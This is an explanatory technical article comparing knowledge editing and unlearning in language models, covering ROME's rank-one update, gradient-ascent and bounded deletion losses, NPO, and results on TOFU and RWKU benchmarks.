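# Are deleting, strengthening and inserting a language model's knowledge the same operation?

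## How a language model stores a fact and what would count as the same operation

A large language model is a neural network that predicts text one token at a time, where a token is a word or a piece of a word. Given some text, it computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. After "The Space Needle is located in the city of", a GPT model reliably ranks "Seattle" first. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) used this example in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, their study of where a network stores such facts.

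The model computes the answer from its weights, the billions of numbers learned in training, rather than looking it up in a database. A lasting change to the answer therefore requires changing some of those weights. We might want the model to stop answering "Seattle" (deletion), to answer "Seattle" with a higher probability or in response to phrasings it now gets wrong (strengthening), or to answer "Paris" instead (insertion).

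Research on unlearning mostly concerns deletion, for reasons ranging from privacy law to keeping knowledge of bioweapons out of models. Research on knowledge editing mostly concerns insertion, usually to correct or update a fact. The two fields have developed largely separately, and researchers disagree about how they are related. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Editing as Unlearning*, treat deletion as a special case of editing in which the new answer is a refusal or an empty response. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, hold that overwriting an answer is not unlearning, because the influence of the old training data stays in the model. Both can be right if they mean different things by "the same", but understanding how requires some knowledge of how a model stores a fact.

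### From a prompt to an answer

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer turns each token of the prompt into a vector, called an embedding, and passes these vectors through a stack of layers: 48 of them in the largest version of GPT-2, 28 in GPT-J, two older models on which much of this research rests. Every token position keeps its own vector, and each layer adds something to it:

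$$x_i^{\ell} = x_i^{\ell-1} + a_i^{\ell} + m_i^{\ell}$$

Here $x_i^{\ell}$ is the vector at position $i$ after layer $\ell$, $a_i^{\ell}$ is the contribution of attention, and $m_i^{\ell}$ is the contribution of the MLP (multilayer perceptron). Researchers call the running sum the residual stream. Attention mixes in vectors from the current and earlier positions, and is the only part of the network that moves information between positions. The MLP works on each position separately. It multiplies the vector by one matrix, applies a simple nonlinear function, and multiplies the result by a second matrix. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into next-token probabilities.

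Because layers only add to the stream, a later layer can use or cancel what an earlier one wrote there. A fact can therefore be present halfway through the network but absent from the answer, which makes the word "deletion" ambiguous.

Researchers write a fact as a triple of subject, relation and object, such as (Space Needle, is located in the city of, Seattle). The triple is their notation, and the weights may not contain a matching unit. Researchers can observe the probability, $p_\theta(o \mid s, r)$, that a model with weights $\theta$ gives object $o$ when a prompt names subject $s$ and relation $r$. That probability varies with the prompt's wording, so holding a fact is a matter of degree.

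### Two stages of recall

In the Space Needle prompt, the subject comes early and the answer has to appear after "of", so the network must combine the subject and the relation somewhere in between. *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (Geva, Bastings and colleagues, 2023) identifies where this happens in GPT-2 and GPT-J, using about 1,200 prompts for each model that it already completed correctly.

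One experiment blocked attention from the final position to the subject's tokens across a window of middle and upper layers, and the probability of the right answer fell by up to 60%. Blocking attention to the other words of the prompt, which carry the relation, lowered that probability by 35% to 45%, and the largest drops came at earlier layers. So the relation reaches the final position before the subject's information does.

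To see what the subject's vector contains by then, Geva and colleagues projected it onto the vocabulary and looked at the 50 top-scoring tokens. For "Iron Man" these included "Marvel", "Ultron", "armor" and "Stark". At the last token of the subject's name, close to half of the top tokens in the upper layers also appeared in Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject, far more than at other positions. To find the source of these related tokens, they zeroed the early MLP contributions in GPT-2, which cut the tokens' share by about 88%, while zeroing attention cut it by less than 30%.

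The model still has to extract the answer from the many associations in the subject's vector. In 68.2% of the GPT-2 prompts, at least one attention layer wrote an update to the final position whose top token was the model's eventual answer. MLP layers did so in 31.3%. The attention layers did more than copy a finished result, since the right attribute ranked on average about 1,000th in the subject's vector before this step.

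Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanistic Unlearning*, call the two stages fact lookup and attribute extraction, and locate both in newer models, Gemma-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3-8B. For the Space Needle, early and middle MLP layers would add to the vector at "Needle" much of what the model associates with the tower, such as Seattle, the observation deck and the 1962 fair. Later layers would then extract the city, mostly through attention, because the prompt requires one.

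Storage and extraction are not cleanly separated. Geva and colleagues found that in 30% of extraction events in GPT-2 and 39% in GPT-J, an attention head (one of the parallel units that make up an attention layer) linked the subject to the attribute in its own weights. So some facts are stored partly in the components that extract them. *Summing Up The Facts* (Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda, 2024) describes recall as several independent mechanisms whose contributions to the correct answer add up. If this is right, disabling one mechanism may leave the others still contributing to the answer "Seattle".

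### MLP weights as a key-value memory

How could two matrices hold a fact? The usual answer goes back to Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*. Leaving out constant terms, they write the MLP as

$$\mathrm{FF}(x) = f(xK^{\top})\,V = \sum_i f(x \cdot k_i)\, v_i$$

Each row $k_i$ of the first matrix is a key, and the matching row $v_i$ of the second is a value. When the incoming vector $x$ resembles a key, the function $f$ returns a large coefficient and the layer adds a large share of the corresponding value to the stream. In one illustration, a key responds to text that describes a period of time and ends in "a", and its value makes "while" more likely as the next word.

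In the model they studied, a typical input activated hundreds of such pairs in each layer, and the layer's combined output usually favoured a token that none of the individual values ranked first. This suggests that a fact, such as the Space Needle being in Seattle, is not stored in a single pair. Superposition makes it even harder to match a fact to one pair. *Deep Learning Models Also Recall Features* (2026) explains superposition as models representing far more features than they have neurons, and so spreading each feature over many neurons.

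Meng and colleagues therefore treat the whole second matrix, $W$, as a linear associative memory, meaning that $Wk \approx v$ for many pairs of vectors at once. The key $k$ is the activity that a subject's last token produces inside the MLP, and $v$ is the vector that the layer adds in response. On this reading, storing the Seattle fact means that $W$ maps the Space Needle's key to a vector that favours Seattle. To insert Paris, their method ROME changes $W$ with a rank-one update (a change built from two vectors) so that the same key maps to a different vector. Because $W$ also serves every other subject, a change made for one key can disturb subjects whose keys point in similar directions.

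An MLP can store facts this way. In *Stuffing MLPs Full of Facts*, Dugan, Garcia and colleagues (2025) built MLPs directly as key-value stores and got one-layer transformers to use them, but only after changes such as removing the residual connections around the MLP. They say it is still unclear how ordinary trained models store facts.

This picture is tentative, and *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?* (Niu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) calls it "at best, an oversimplification". The editing methods this picture inspired also work on grammar, such as whether "this" or "these" goes with a noun, and an edit to a fact often fails to carry over to the reversed statement. If a model is edited to say that the capital of Canada is Rome but does not then say that Rome is the capital of Canada, the edit may have changed only a habit of wording and not the model's knowledge.

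Where a fact is stored may also vary between model families. In *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025) confirmed the early-MLP pattern in GPT and LLaMA models, but found that early attention contributed more than the MLPs in Qwen-based models.

*Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2026) challenges the idea that the MLP stores facts. In small transformers trained on random facts, each subject's embedding held all its attributes superimposed, and the MLP selected the one that the relation called for. When the researchers froze the MLP and gave the subjects new embeddings that encoded entirely new facts, the MLP retrieved many of those facts without retraining. In such a network, editing the MLP to alter one fact would mean changing a selector that all facts share. Whether large models work this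 way is an open question. In Llama, Qwen and Phi models, attributes were much easier to read with linear probes (simple classifiers on the internal vectors) in the middle and later layers than in the input embeddings, which fits the gradual enrichment that Geva and colleagues described in 2023.

The key-value picture is still useful as a working model because it gives a formula for writing to a layer, and the formula often produces the intended answer. But we can't conclude from it that the overwritten information is gone.

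### Deletion, strengthening and insertion

A change in the weights from $\theta$ to $\theta'$ is an insertion if the model now gives a new object for the subject and relation, whether or not it gave another before. It is a strengthening if the model already favoured an object and now gives it with higher probability or in more contexts. It is a deletion if the model no longer gives an object it used to give.

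All of these definitions concern behaviour, but some are stricter than others. For Li and colleagues, editing requires the new model's output on a prompt to equal a chosen answer $y^*$, while unlearning requires only that it differ from the old answer $y$. "Paris", "I don't know" and gibberish would all count as deleting "Seattle". *On the Hidden Costs of Counterfactual Knowledge Training in LLM Unlearning* (2026) reports that unlearning methods mainly lower the probability of the unwanted text, train the model to refuse, or train in a substitute answer. The last of these is also an insertion, because it specifies the new answer, so replacing Seattle with Paris belongs to both categories.

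None of this shows whether the information was suppressed or removed. Suppression hides information that is still in the weights, while removal leaves weights from which nobody can recover it. A model that declines every question about the Space Needle may still encode Seattle, unchanged, in the vector at "Needle". A model that answers "Paris" may too, so the same question applies to insertions as much as to deletions.

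Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, give removal an exact meaning. The World Health Organization dates from 1948. Imagine that the true date had been 1949, that a developer had trained the model in that world, and that the developer had then applied the same unlearning method. If the method removes the date, the final weights should not be predictably different in the two worlds. Formally, with $Y$ the correct answer and $U(\theta)$ the weights after unlearning,

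$$I(U(\theta);\, Y) = 0$$

where $I$ is mutual information, the amount that one quantity reveals about another. The definition applies only to facts that nobody could guess from general knowledge.

Yoon and colleagues require the unlearned model to be approximately indistinguishable from one trained from scratch on the training data $D$ without the forget set $F$, the examples whose influence should be removed. This standard applies to documents, so if $F$ is a single travel guide, the retrained model will still have learned about Seattle from many other documents, and a perfect unlearning method should leave the answer unchanged. That is the right result for a copyright claim, but it is useless for removing a dangerous fact, where Deeb and Roger's standard is the relevant one.

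In practice, unlearning falls well short of either. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), a survey, classes most gradient-based methods as behavioural suppression. It also describes a middle level, where the knowledge is weaker inside the network but not gone.

### Four senses of "the same operation"

Two changes to a model may share an objective and differ only in the target. Luo, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *KnowledgeSmith*, make the case for editing and unlearning with one formula:

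$$\theta' = \arg\min_{\theta'} \; \mathcal{L}_{\text{task}}(\theta'; Q^+) + \lambda_{\text{pres}}\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{pres}}(\theta'; Q^-) + \lambda_{\text{reg}}\, R(\theta', \theta)$$

The first term pulls the model's answers on the prompts $Q^+$ towards a target distribution. The second penalises any change on the prompts $Q^-$, where answers should stay as they were. The third keeps the new weights near the old ones, and the two $\lambda$s set how much each penalty counts. For editing, the target is the new fact. For unlearning, it is a neutral distribution that favours no particular object. Strengthening also fits, with a target that puts more probability on the object the model already ranks first. The three operations do share this form, but that is a weak kind of sameness, because the formula would equally describe training a model to answer cooking questions in French and doesn't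 specify what the network does to meet the target.

In a stricter sense, two changes are the same operation only if they act on the same parts of the network. An edit that changes the model's answer from "Seattle" to "Paris" can alter either the MLP layers that enrich the vector at "Needle" or the later layers that extract a city from that vector, and the output may be identical either way.

Even within one matrix, changes to the weights may differ in kind. An update can rewrite the value that the Space Needle's key retrieves, leave that value in place and add a stronger signal for Paris, or strengthen the existing signal for Seattle. Each leaves the matrix storing something different, but the model's answer to a single prompt will not show which change was made.

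Finally, the operations could be the same in their consequences, which is the sense that matters to anyone who has to rely on the change. The consequences are whether the change reaches rephrasings of the fact and leaves unrelated facts unchanged (its locality), what else it damages, and how easily further training undoes it.

Editing and unlearning can share an objective and still have different effects. Luo and colleagues put both into one formula, but in their experiments edits tended to spread too far into related facts, while unlearning tended not to spread far enough. They used a different algorithm for each, AlphaEdit for editing and ReLearn for unlearning, so the difference may come from the algorithms as much as from the operations.

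An example in both *KnowledgeSmith* and the position paper by Yoon and colleagues shows the same split without any experiment. It concerns how changing a model's knowledge that Paris is the capital of France should affect the statement that the Eiffel Tower stands in the French capital. Inserting Lyon as the capital makes the statement false, so a consistent model should reject it. Strengthening Paris should change nothing about the statement. If the fact is deleted, logic doesn't determine whether the model may still make the statement, so somebody has to decide. The same formula covers all three operations, but a good outcome is defined differently for each.

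Two changes with the same name can be different operations if they are made at different places in the model. Guo and colleagues reasoned that if an edit alters only extraction, the old attribute stays in the residual stream and an adversary may find another way to get it out, so they targeted lookup. By that reasoning, deleting "Seattle" at lookup could have less in common with deleting it at extraction than with an insertion that also rewrites the lookup.

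## One update rule for all three changes

The strongest argument that deletion, strengthening and insertion are one operation is that the objective of Luo and colleagues can express all three. It combines a task loss, which pulls the model towards a target distribution $q$, with two penalties that limit the side effects and the size of the change. Only $q$ has to differ between the three changes. For insertion it encodes the new fact, for deletion it favours no particular answer, and for strengthening it can put all its probability on the answer the model already gives.

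With the usual training loss, this shared form becomes a shared update. A language model gives every token a score, called a logit $z_j$, and converts the scores into probabilities $p_j = e^{z_j} / \sum_i e^{z_i}$. Training normally minimises the cross-entropy, $-\sum_j q_j \log p_j$. Since $\log p_j = z_j - \log \sum_i e^{z_i}$, the derivative of the loss with respect to $z_j$ is $p_j - q_j$, and gradient descent pushes each logit by an amount proportional to

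$$q_j - p_j$$

The update pushes each token's logit by its target probability $q$ minus its current probability. Suppose the model gives "Seattle" a probability of 0.9 and "Paris" 0.001. Inserting Paris pushes its logit up by 0.999 and Seattle's down by 0.9. Strengthening Seattle pushes its logit up by 0.1. Deleting Seattle with a neutral target that leaves it at 0.01 pushes its logit down by 0.89. A programmer could run all three with the same code, changing only $q$.

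### Writing to a linear memory

The same thing happens inside a single layer. Meng and colleagues treat the second MLP matrix $W$ as a memory that maps a subject's key $k$ to a value. Suppose the layer should return $v_*$ for this key instead of $Wk$. The difference is $r = v_* - Wk$, and the smallest change to $W$ that supplies it is

$$\Delta = \frac{r\,k^{\top}}{k^{\top}k}$$

Any change that works must map $k$ to $r$. The smallest such change has no effect on inputs at right angles to $k$, because any effect on them would make the change larger without helping the edit. Its size (the square root of the sum of its squared entries) is $\|r\| / \|k\|$. It shifts the output for any other key $k'$ by $r$ times $(k \cdot k')/(k \cdot k)$, so the damage to another subject depends on how much its key overlaps with the edited one.

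As a toy example, let the Space Needle's key be $(1, 0)$ and the CN Tower's be $(0.6, 0.8)$. Both keys have length 1, and their overlap is 0.6. Let the values for Seattle, Paris and Toronto be vectors of length 1 at right angles to one another.

| Change to the Space Needle's value | $r$ | Size of the weight change | Shift in the CN Tower's output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insert Paris | $v_{\text{Paris}} - v_{\text{Seattle}}$ | 1.41 | 0.85 |
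| Delete Seattle | $-v_{\text{Seattle}}$ | 1 | 0.6 |
| Strengthen Seattle by 20% | $0.2\,v_{\text{Seattle}}$ | 0.2 | 0.12 |

In this memory, the three changes differ only in the vector $r$. Deletion is strengthening by minus 100%, so the vectors for these two changes lie on the same line. Insertion is a deletion plus a write into the empty slot, so its size is $\sqrt{1^2 + 1^2}$. The side effects follow the same arithmetic, so after the insertion the CN Tower's output contains 0.6 of Paris and minus 0.6 of Seattle in addition to Toronto. Strengthening requires a small change here mostly because the requested increase is only 20%, and doubling Seattle's value would require exactly as large a change as deleting it.

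ROME, the editing method of Meng and colleagues, uses a more careful version of the same update. It looks for the change that disturbs the stored pairs least, which may not be the smallest matrix. If $W$ already fits those pairs as well as any matrix can, the extra error from a change $\Delta$ is $\sum_i \|\Delta k_i\|^2$, summed over the stored keys. Minimising this sum while requiring $\Delta k_* = r$ gives

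$$\hat{W} = W + \Lambda\,(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}, \qquad \Lambda = \frac{v_* - Wk_*}{(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}k_*}$$

where $C = KK^{\top}$ records which directions the stored keys commonly point in. Meng and colleagues estimate it from a sample of Wikipedia text. The factor $C^{-1}$ turns the update away from directions that many other subjects use.

In the toy example, which has only two keys to protect, the covariance term removes the interference completely. $C^{-1}k_*$ is $(1, -0.75)$, which is at right angles to the CN Tower's key, so the CN Tower's output doesn't change. However, the weight change grows by 25% in every row of the table, to 1.77 for insertion, 1.25 for deletion and 0.25 for strengthening. A real layer has to handle far more keys than it has dimensions, so no update can be at right angles to all of them, and the covariance term can only reduce the interference, in the same proportion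 for all three changes.

The formula is the same for all three operations, but ROME's way of finding the value $v_*$ treats them less alike. ROME computes the key by averaging the layer's activity at the subject's last token over 50 short random prefixes. It finds the value by running gradient descent on a vector $z$ that stands in for the layer's output, minimising $-\log p(o_*)$ for the target object $o_*$. A second term in that loss keeps the model's predictions for prompts of the form "Space Needle is a" close to what they were, so that the edit doesn't change what kind of thing the model describes the subject as.

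For insertion, $o_*$ is "Paris", and for strengthening it is "Seattle", but deletion has no $o_*$ to supply. The toy example avoided this problem by setting the value to zero. In a real model, though, the Space Needle's key retrieves whatever the layer stores about the tower, so zeroing the output would remove information about its observation deck as well as its city.

### The push on the correct answer

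Many unlearning methods avoid choosing a target. They take the ordinary training loss on the forget set and reverse its sign, a procedure called gradient ascent. Let $p$ be the probability of the correct answer and $z$ its logit. From the definition of the probabilities,

$$\frac{\partial \log p}{\partial z} = 1 - p, \qquad \frac{\partial p}{\partial z} = p(1-p)$$

Ordinary training minimises $-\log p$, which pushes $z$ up with force $1 - p$, so the push fades as $p$ nears 1. Gradient ascent minimises $\log p$, which pushes $z$ down with the same force. This downward push is weakest when $p$ is near 1 and approaches its maximum as $p$ nears 0, when the fact is already deleted.

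An alternative is to minimise $-\log(1-p)$. By the chain rule, its derivative with respect to the logit is $p(1-p)/(1-p) = p$, so the downward push on the logit is strong at first and shrinks towards zero as $p$ falls.

| Change | Loss | Push on Seattle's logit at $p = 0.9$ | At $p = 0.01$ | Target $q$ that gives the same push |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strengthening | $-\log p$ | +0.10 | +0.99 | All on Seattle |
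| Insertion of Paris | $-\log p_{\text{Paris}}$ | −0.90 | −0.01 | All on Paris |
| Deletion, gradient ascent | $\log p$ | −0.10 | −0.99 | None once $p$ is below 0.5 |
| Deletion, bounded | $-\log(1-p)$ | −0.90 | −0.01 | The other answers, rescaled |

The last column gives the target $q$ that would make $q - p$ equal to the push from each loss. For gradient ascent, $q$ would have to give Seattle a probability of $2p - 1$, which is 0.8 when $p$ is 0.9 and zero when $p$ is 0.5. When $p$ is below 0.5, $2p - 1$ is negative and can't be a probability, so no target makes gradient ascent fit the shared objective. Gradient ascent reverses strengthening, so it moves the model away from a target, which is not the same as moving it towards another one.

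The bounded loss does fit the update rule. Its target is the model's current distribution with Seattle removed and the remaining answers scaled up to sum to 1. If the model gives Seattle 0.9 and Portland 0.06, the target gives Portland 0.6, because Portland held 60% of the remaining 0.1. The loss doesn't specify a replacement answer, so Portland becomes the most likely answer in the target only because the model already ranked it highest among the wrong answers. Insertion and bounded deletion push "Seattle" down equally hard but differ in which answers receive the freed probability.

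These forces act on the logits for a single token. Real updates change weights that many prompts share, so the second most likely token may not become the most likely. Guo and colleagues used the bounded loss for unlearning and a standard cross-entropy loss towards the false answer for editing. Both objectives included the same two extra terms, one on the remaining facts and one on general text. The researchers preferred the bounded loss to gradient ascent because it was more stable and had fewer side effects. They note that gradient ascent rewards pushing a fact's log-probability below that of a model that had never learned it.

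### Why gradient ascent does not stop

For one small step, deletion by gradient ascent is strengthening with the sign reversed. A step of gradient descent on one example changes the loss on another by about minus the learning rate times the dot product of their gradients. *How Hard Can It Be?* (2026) uses this relation to analyse conflicts between forgetting and retaining. For a single matrix, the dot product of the gradients equals the dot product of the two keys times the dot product of the two error signals. If a descent step that strengthens the model's knowledge of the Space Needle's city slightly lowers the loss on a neighbouring fact, an ascent step of the same size raises that loss by about the same amount.

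The symmetry fails over many steps. Gradient ascent is meant to retrace training backwards, and on the logit it does: training pushed with 0.99 when $p$ was 0.01 and with 0.1 when $p$ was 0.9, and ascent applies the same forces in reverse order. But the ascent update doesn't depend on where training started, so ascent continues past the logit of a model that had never seen the fact.

Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, measured what gradient ascent does to a language model. They trained Llama-2-7B-chat on TOFU, a benchmark with 20 questions about each of 200 invented authors, and then tried to make it unlearn some of them. They tested statistically whether the unlearned model's outputs could be told apart from those of a model never trained on the forgotten authors, and counted a p-value above 0.05 as meaningful forgetting. When the forget set was 1% of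 the authors, gradient ascent did best at the sixth step and then deteriorated sharply. With 5% or 10%, it never reached 0.05. General performance fell to zero and the model produced gibberish.

They also proved that in a simple logistic model with nearly unrelated inputs, gradient ascent moves the weights away from their starting values by a distance that grows in proportion to the number of steps. *Stable Forgetting* (2025) proves that in multilayer networks, ascent on the cross-entropy can make both weights and gradients grow without bound. It proposes passing the trainable weights through a bounded function, which limits their size whatever the loss does.

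The damage to other facts grows too. *Forgetting Has Neighbors* (2026) works this out exactly for linear regression, where ascent multiplies the error on the deleted point at every step. For inputs of length 1, the squared error on another point rises, to leading order, by

$$c^2 \sigma^2 \left[(1 + 2\eta)^T - 1\right]^2$$

where $c$ is the overlap between that point's input and the deleted one, $\eta$ the learning rate, $T$ the number of steps and $\sigma^2$ the noise variance. Take an overlap of 0.6, as in the toy memory, and a learning rate of 0.1. Ten steps raise the neighbour's squared error by about 9.7 times the noise variance, and twenty steps by about 500 times. The rank-one deletion, with the same overlap, moved the neighbour's output by 0.6 once and was finished. Linear regression exaggerates the speed, because its error signal can grow without limit while the push on a logit never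 exceeds 1. The role of the overlap is the same in both.

### Deletion losses that stop

Most repairs either make the push fade or give it somewhere to arrive. The negative preference optimization (NPO) of Zhang and colleagues does the former. It multiplies the gradient of ascent by a weight

$$w = \frac{2\,p^{\beta}}{p^{\beta} + p_{\text{ref}}^{\beta}}$$

where $p_{\text{ref}}$ is the probability the original model gave the answer and $\beta$ is a constant. The weight is 1 at the start. With $\beta = 1$, it has dropped to about 0.02 by the time the probability is a hundredth of its original value. As $\beta$ goes to zero the method turns back into gradient ascent. In the logistic model, NPO's distance from the starting weights grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so it still drifts, but very slowly. On TOFU, NPO combined with ordinary training on the retain set was the only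 method that achieved meaningful forgetting of 10% of the authors while largely keeping the model's other abilities. With tuned weights it managed 50% and 90%.

The repairs that supply a destination vary in how specific it is. *Label Smoothing Improves Gradient Ascent in LLM Unlearning* (2025) mixes in training on safe answers, which partly redirects the divergent update. *BLADE* (2026) asks only for a level of uncertainty. Its loss on each token is

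$$\max(0,\; \tau \log V - H)$$

where $H$ is the entropy of the model's prediction (how evenly it spreads its probability), $V$ is the size of the vocabulary and $\tau$ is a fraction below 1. Since $\log V$ is the largest possible entropy, the loss rewards spreading the probability out until it reaches a set share of that maximum. From then on the gradient is exactly zero. UNDIAL, an earlier method, lowers the correct token's logit in a frozen copy of the model and trains towards the result. The push on the correct answer is then $q - p$, the same rule as for insertion.

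A push that fades may fade too early. In *Crossing the Margin Cliff*, Yin, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran fourteen unlearning methods on Llama-3 models of three sizes, again on TOFU. At the position in each answer where the model was least certain, they measured the margin, which is the log-probability of the correct token minus that of its strongest rival. For the smallest model size, the average margin was −4.01 in a reference model that had never trained on the forgotten authors. The fourteen methods stopped between −2.33 and −0.14, so the correct token trailed its rival by less than it did in the reference model. Across all three sizes, this happened in 41 of 42 cases. In the remaining case, the margin fell below the reference, but the model had lost much of its general knowledge.

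Yin and colleagues explain the limit as a balance between the deletion push and the retain loss. The retain set shares much of its wording with the forget set (about 44% of the distinct word pairs in the forget set also occur in it), so training on it raises the probability of the forgotten tokens again. Once the deletion push has faded, the retain loss determines where the model settles. This is plausible for NPO and its relatives, but it can't be the full explanation. The push doesn't vanish as $p$ goes to zero for UNDIAL or for the methods that combine gradient ascent with a retain loss, yet these methods mostly stopped in the same band. Yin and colleagues assume the limit for them instead of deriving it.

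Their own fix adds a push that depends on the gap between the model's margin and the reference model's, so it stays strong until the gap closes. It moved the models past the reference in 66 of 70 tests. But it overshot. In the smallest model, the average margin ended 30.8 below the reference, and the general utility score fell from 0.27 to 0.11. The main version also needs the reference model, though a variant does not. Getting that model in practice means retraining without the forget set, which unlearning is supposed to avoid. Most of the difficulty is knowing where to stop, because deletion, unlike insertion and strengthening, has no stopping point of its own and needs one from outside.

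### Deleting with an editing method

One way to handle deletion is to name a replacement answer. Li and colleagues gave editing methods "I don't know" as the new answer and compared them with standard unlearning methods. In the toy memory, this is an insertion in every respect. If the refusal is a vector at right angles to the one for Seattle, writing it requires a change of size 1.41, the same as writing Paris.

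One of their tests used 40 world facts that the models had learned in pretraining. The other used 20 facts from invented contracts, which the researchers first taught the models by finetuning. They scored each answer by the share of the correct answer's words it contained. Before any deletion, Llama2-7B scored 0.82 on the world facts and 1.0 on the contracts. A good method scores low on the forget set and high on the retain set. After deletion, the model's scores were as follows:

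| Method | Type | World facts: forget | World facts: retain | Contracts: forget | Contracts: retain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEdit | Editing | 0.08 | 0.69 | 0.05 | 0.25 |
| WISE | Editing | 0.28 | 0.76 | 0.68 | 0.94 |
| ROME | Editing | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Gradient ascent | Unlearning | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.16 | 0.69 |
| Gradient ascent with retain loss | Unlearning | 0.30 | 0.62 | 0.25 | 0.80 |
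| Preference training towards refusals | Unlearning | 0.36 | 0.45 | 0.18 | 0.86 |

AlphaEdit, a descendant of ROME that confines its updates to directions the preserved keys don't use, was clearly the best on the world facts. When the researchers rephrased the questions, its forget score (lower is better) rose only to 0.14, while that of gradient ascent with a retain loss rose from 0.30 to 0.42. On the contracts, AlphaEdit wiped out most of what it should have kept, and the unlearning methods did better. Li and colleagues suggest that pretraining and finetuning may store knowledge differently. The ranking also depends on the model. On Mistral-7B, gradient ascent with a retain loss removed the world facts completely and kept a retain score of 0.52, while AlphaEdit had a forget score of 0.26 and a retain score of 0.66.

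ROME's failure looks like the interference problem from the toy memory, with forty separate edits piling up in one matrix until it stops working. Li and colleagues avoided this with a method that works only for deletion, because deleted facts can all share one refusal while each inserted fact needs its own answer. They joined several questions into one prompt and edited the model to answer it with the refusal. With 80 facts to delete, merging five questions at a time brought ROME to a combined score of 1.62 out of 2. AlphaEdit reached 1.64, and gradient ascent with a retain loss reached 1.60.

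Deleting everything about a person is harder than deleting a list of facts. Han, Gutiérrez-Basulto and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency-Aware Editing for Entity-level Unlearning in Language Models*, adapted the closed-form update to that task. Their method, CAE, collects prompts about the person from Wikidata, paraphrases them and keeps the most informative ones; about 70 are enough. For each prompt it finds a small vector that, added to the model's internal state, makes an answer such as "Unknown" likely. A penalty keeps the altered states close to one another, because separate edits about one person can point in conflicting directions and leave some facts standing. The weight change is then

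$$\Delta = R\,K_f^{\top}\,(K_r K_r^{\top} + K_f K_f^{\top})^{-1}$$

Here $K_f$ holds the keys to delete, $K_r$ the keys to protect and $R$ the required changes in output. The formula applies ROME's approach to many keys at once, with a compromise between the two groups rather than an exact constraint. Only the contents of $R$ make the update a deletion.

Han and colleagues tested the update rule on RWKU, a benchmark of knowledge about real people. They deleted the model's knowledge of one person at a time and averaged the results over 100 people. The forget score covers direct questions, fill-in-the-blank items and adversarial prompts. The neighbour score covers closely related facts that the model should keep.

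| Method | Llama3-8B: forget | Llama3-8B: neighbour | Llama3.1-8B: forget | Llama3.1-8B: neighbour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before deletion | 79.6 | 90.7 | 67.9 | 79.7 |
| CAE | 15.9 | 72.2 | 19.8 | 64.7 |
| MEMIT (ROME for many facts) | 26.6 | 76.4 | 31.9 | 72.2 |
| AlphaEdit | 58.1 | 84.1 | 62.4 | 79.5 |
| NPO | 26.2 | 72.6 | 22.5 | 66.0 |
| Gradient ascent | 41.9 | 79.0 | 36.9 | 75.6 |
| Instructions in the prompt | 12.8 | 55.7 | 12.0 | 19.4 |

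On Llama3-8B, CAE removed much more of the targeted knowledge than NPO and did almost the same damage to neighbouring facts. On Llama3.1-8B the two were close. Putting instructions in the prompt, which doesn't change the weights, suppressed the most but also suppressed many related facts. AlphaEdit, which was so strong in the other study, barely reduced what the model revealed about a person. This is probably because RWKU is a broader test. Li and colleagues asked about the same facts they had edited, while RWKU also tests knowledge of the person in other ways. CAE's results also depended on the type of question. On Llama3-8B, it cut the score on simple questions from 0.72 to 0.09, but the score on multiple-choice questions was still 0.30 afterwards.

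If a deletion does not specify a replacement, the edited model can give a new false answer. Han and colleagues asked edited models which nickname Jackie Chan picked up as a construction worker in Australia. The true answer is "Jackie". The model edited with CAE answered that it could find no information, the one edited with MEMIT answered "The Smiling Assassin", and the one edited with AlphaEdit answered "The Bodyguard". All three edits succeeded under the definition of deletion because none of the models gave the old answer, but two of the models gave a false answer that nobody had requested.

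## Which parts of the network each change acts on

The closed-form update can write Paris, a refusal or a stronger Seattle into any MLP in the network, so whoever makes the edit has to choose the layer. If deletion, strengthening and insertion all worked best in the same place, that would be another reason to treat them as one operation. Two older studies tried all three changes, one on single neurons and one on whole layers. Newer work mostly compares insertion with deletion or studies only one of them.

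### Knowledge neurons

Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, searched for the individual neurons that express a fact in BERT, an early transformer that fills in blanks instead of continuing a text. A neuron here is one key-value pair of an MLP, and its activity is the coefficient that multiplies its value vector. They scored each neuron by

$$\mathrm{Attr}(w) = \bar{w}\int_0^1 \frac{\partial P(\alpha \bar{w})}{\partial w}\, d\alpha$$

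where $\bar{w}$ is the neuron's normal activity and $P$ is the probability of the correct answer when the neuron has a given activity. For each fact they kept the neurons that scored highly on most of its differently worded prompts, which left about four per fact. Most of these "knowledge neurons" were in the top few of BERT's 12 layers. Two facts with the same relation shared 1.23 of them on average, and two facts with different relations shared almost none.

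Dai and colleagues then used the neurons in four ways:

| Change | What they did | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Suppress a fact | Set the neurons' activity to zero | Probability of the correct answer fell by 29% on average |
| Amplify a fact | Doubled the neurons' activity | Probability rose by 31% |
| Update a fact | Subtracted the old answer's embedding from the value vectors and added eight times the new one's | Old answer gone in 48.5% of cases, new answer on top in 34.4% |
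| Erase a relation | Set the value vectors of 20 neurons to zero | Perplexity rose by 37% to 141% on that relation and by 1% to 10% on others |

Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts the right words, so a rise means the model has got worse. The control for the first two rows was to suppress and amplify the neurons that were simply the most active, which changed the probability by less than 2%. In the third row, editing random neurons never produced the new answer.

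So the same few neurons could weaken or strengthen a fact by similar amounts. The integral in the score equals the answer's probability with the neuron at its normal activity minus its probability with the neuron at zero. Dai and colleagues therefore selected neurons by how much suppressing them would lower the answer's probability, so the fall they found under suppression was to be expected. Amplification is the fairer test because the neurons were not selected for its effect. A 29% fall is also far from a deletion, since an answer with a probability of 0.9 would drop to 0.64 and still be the most likely.

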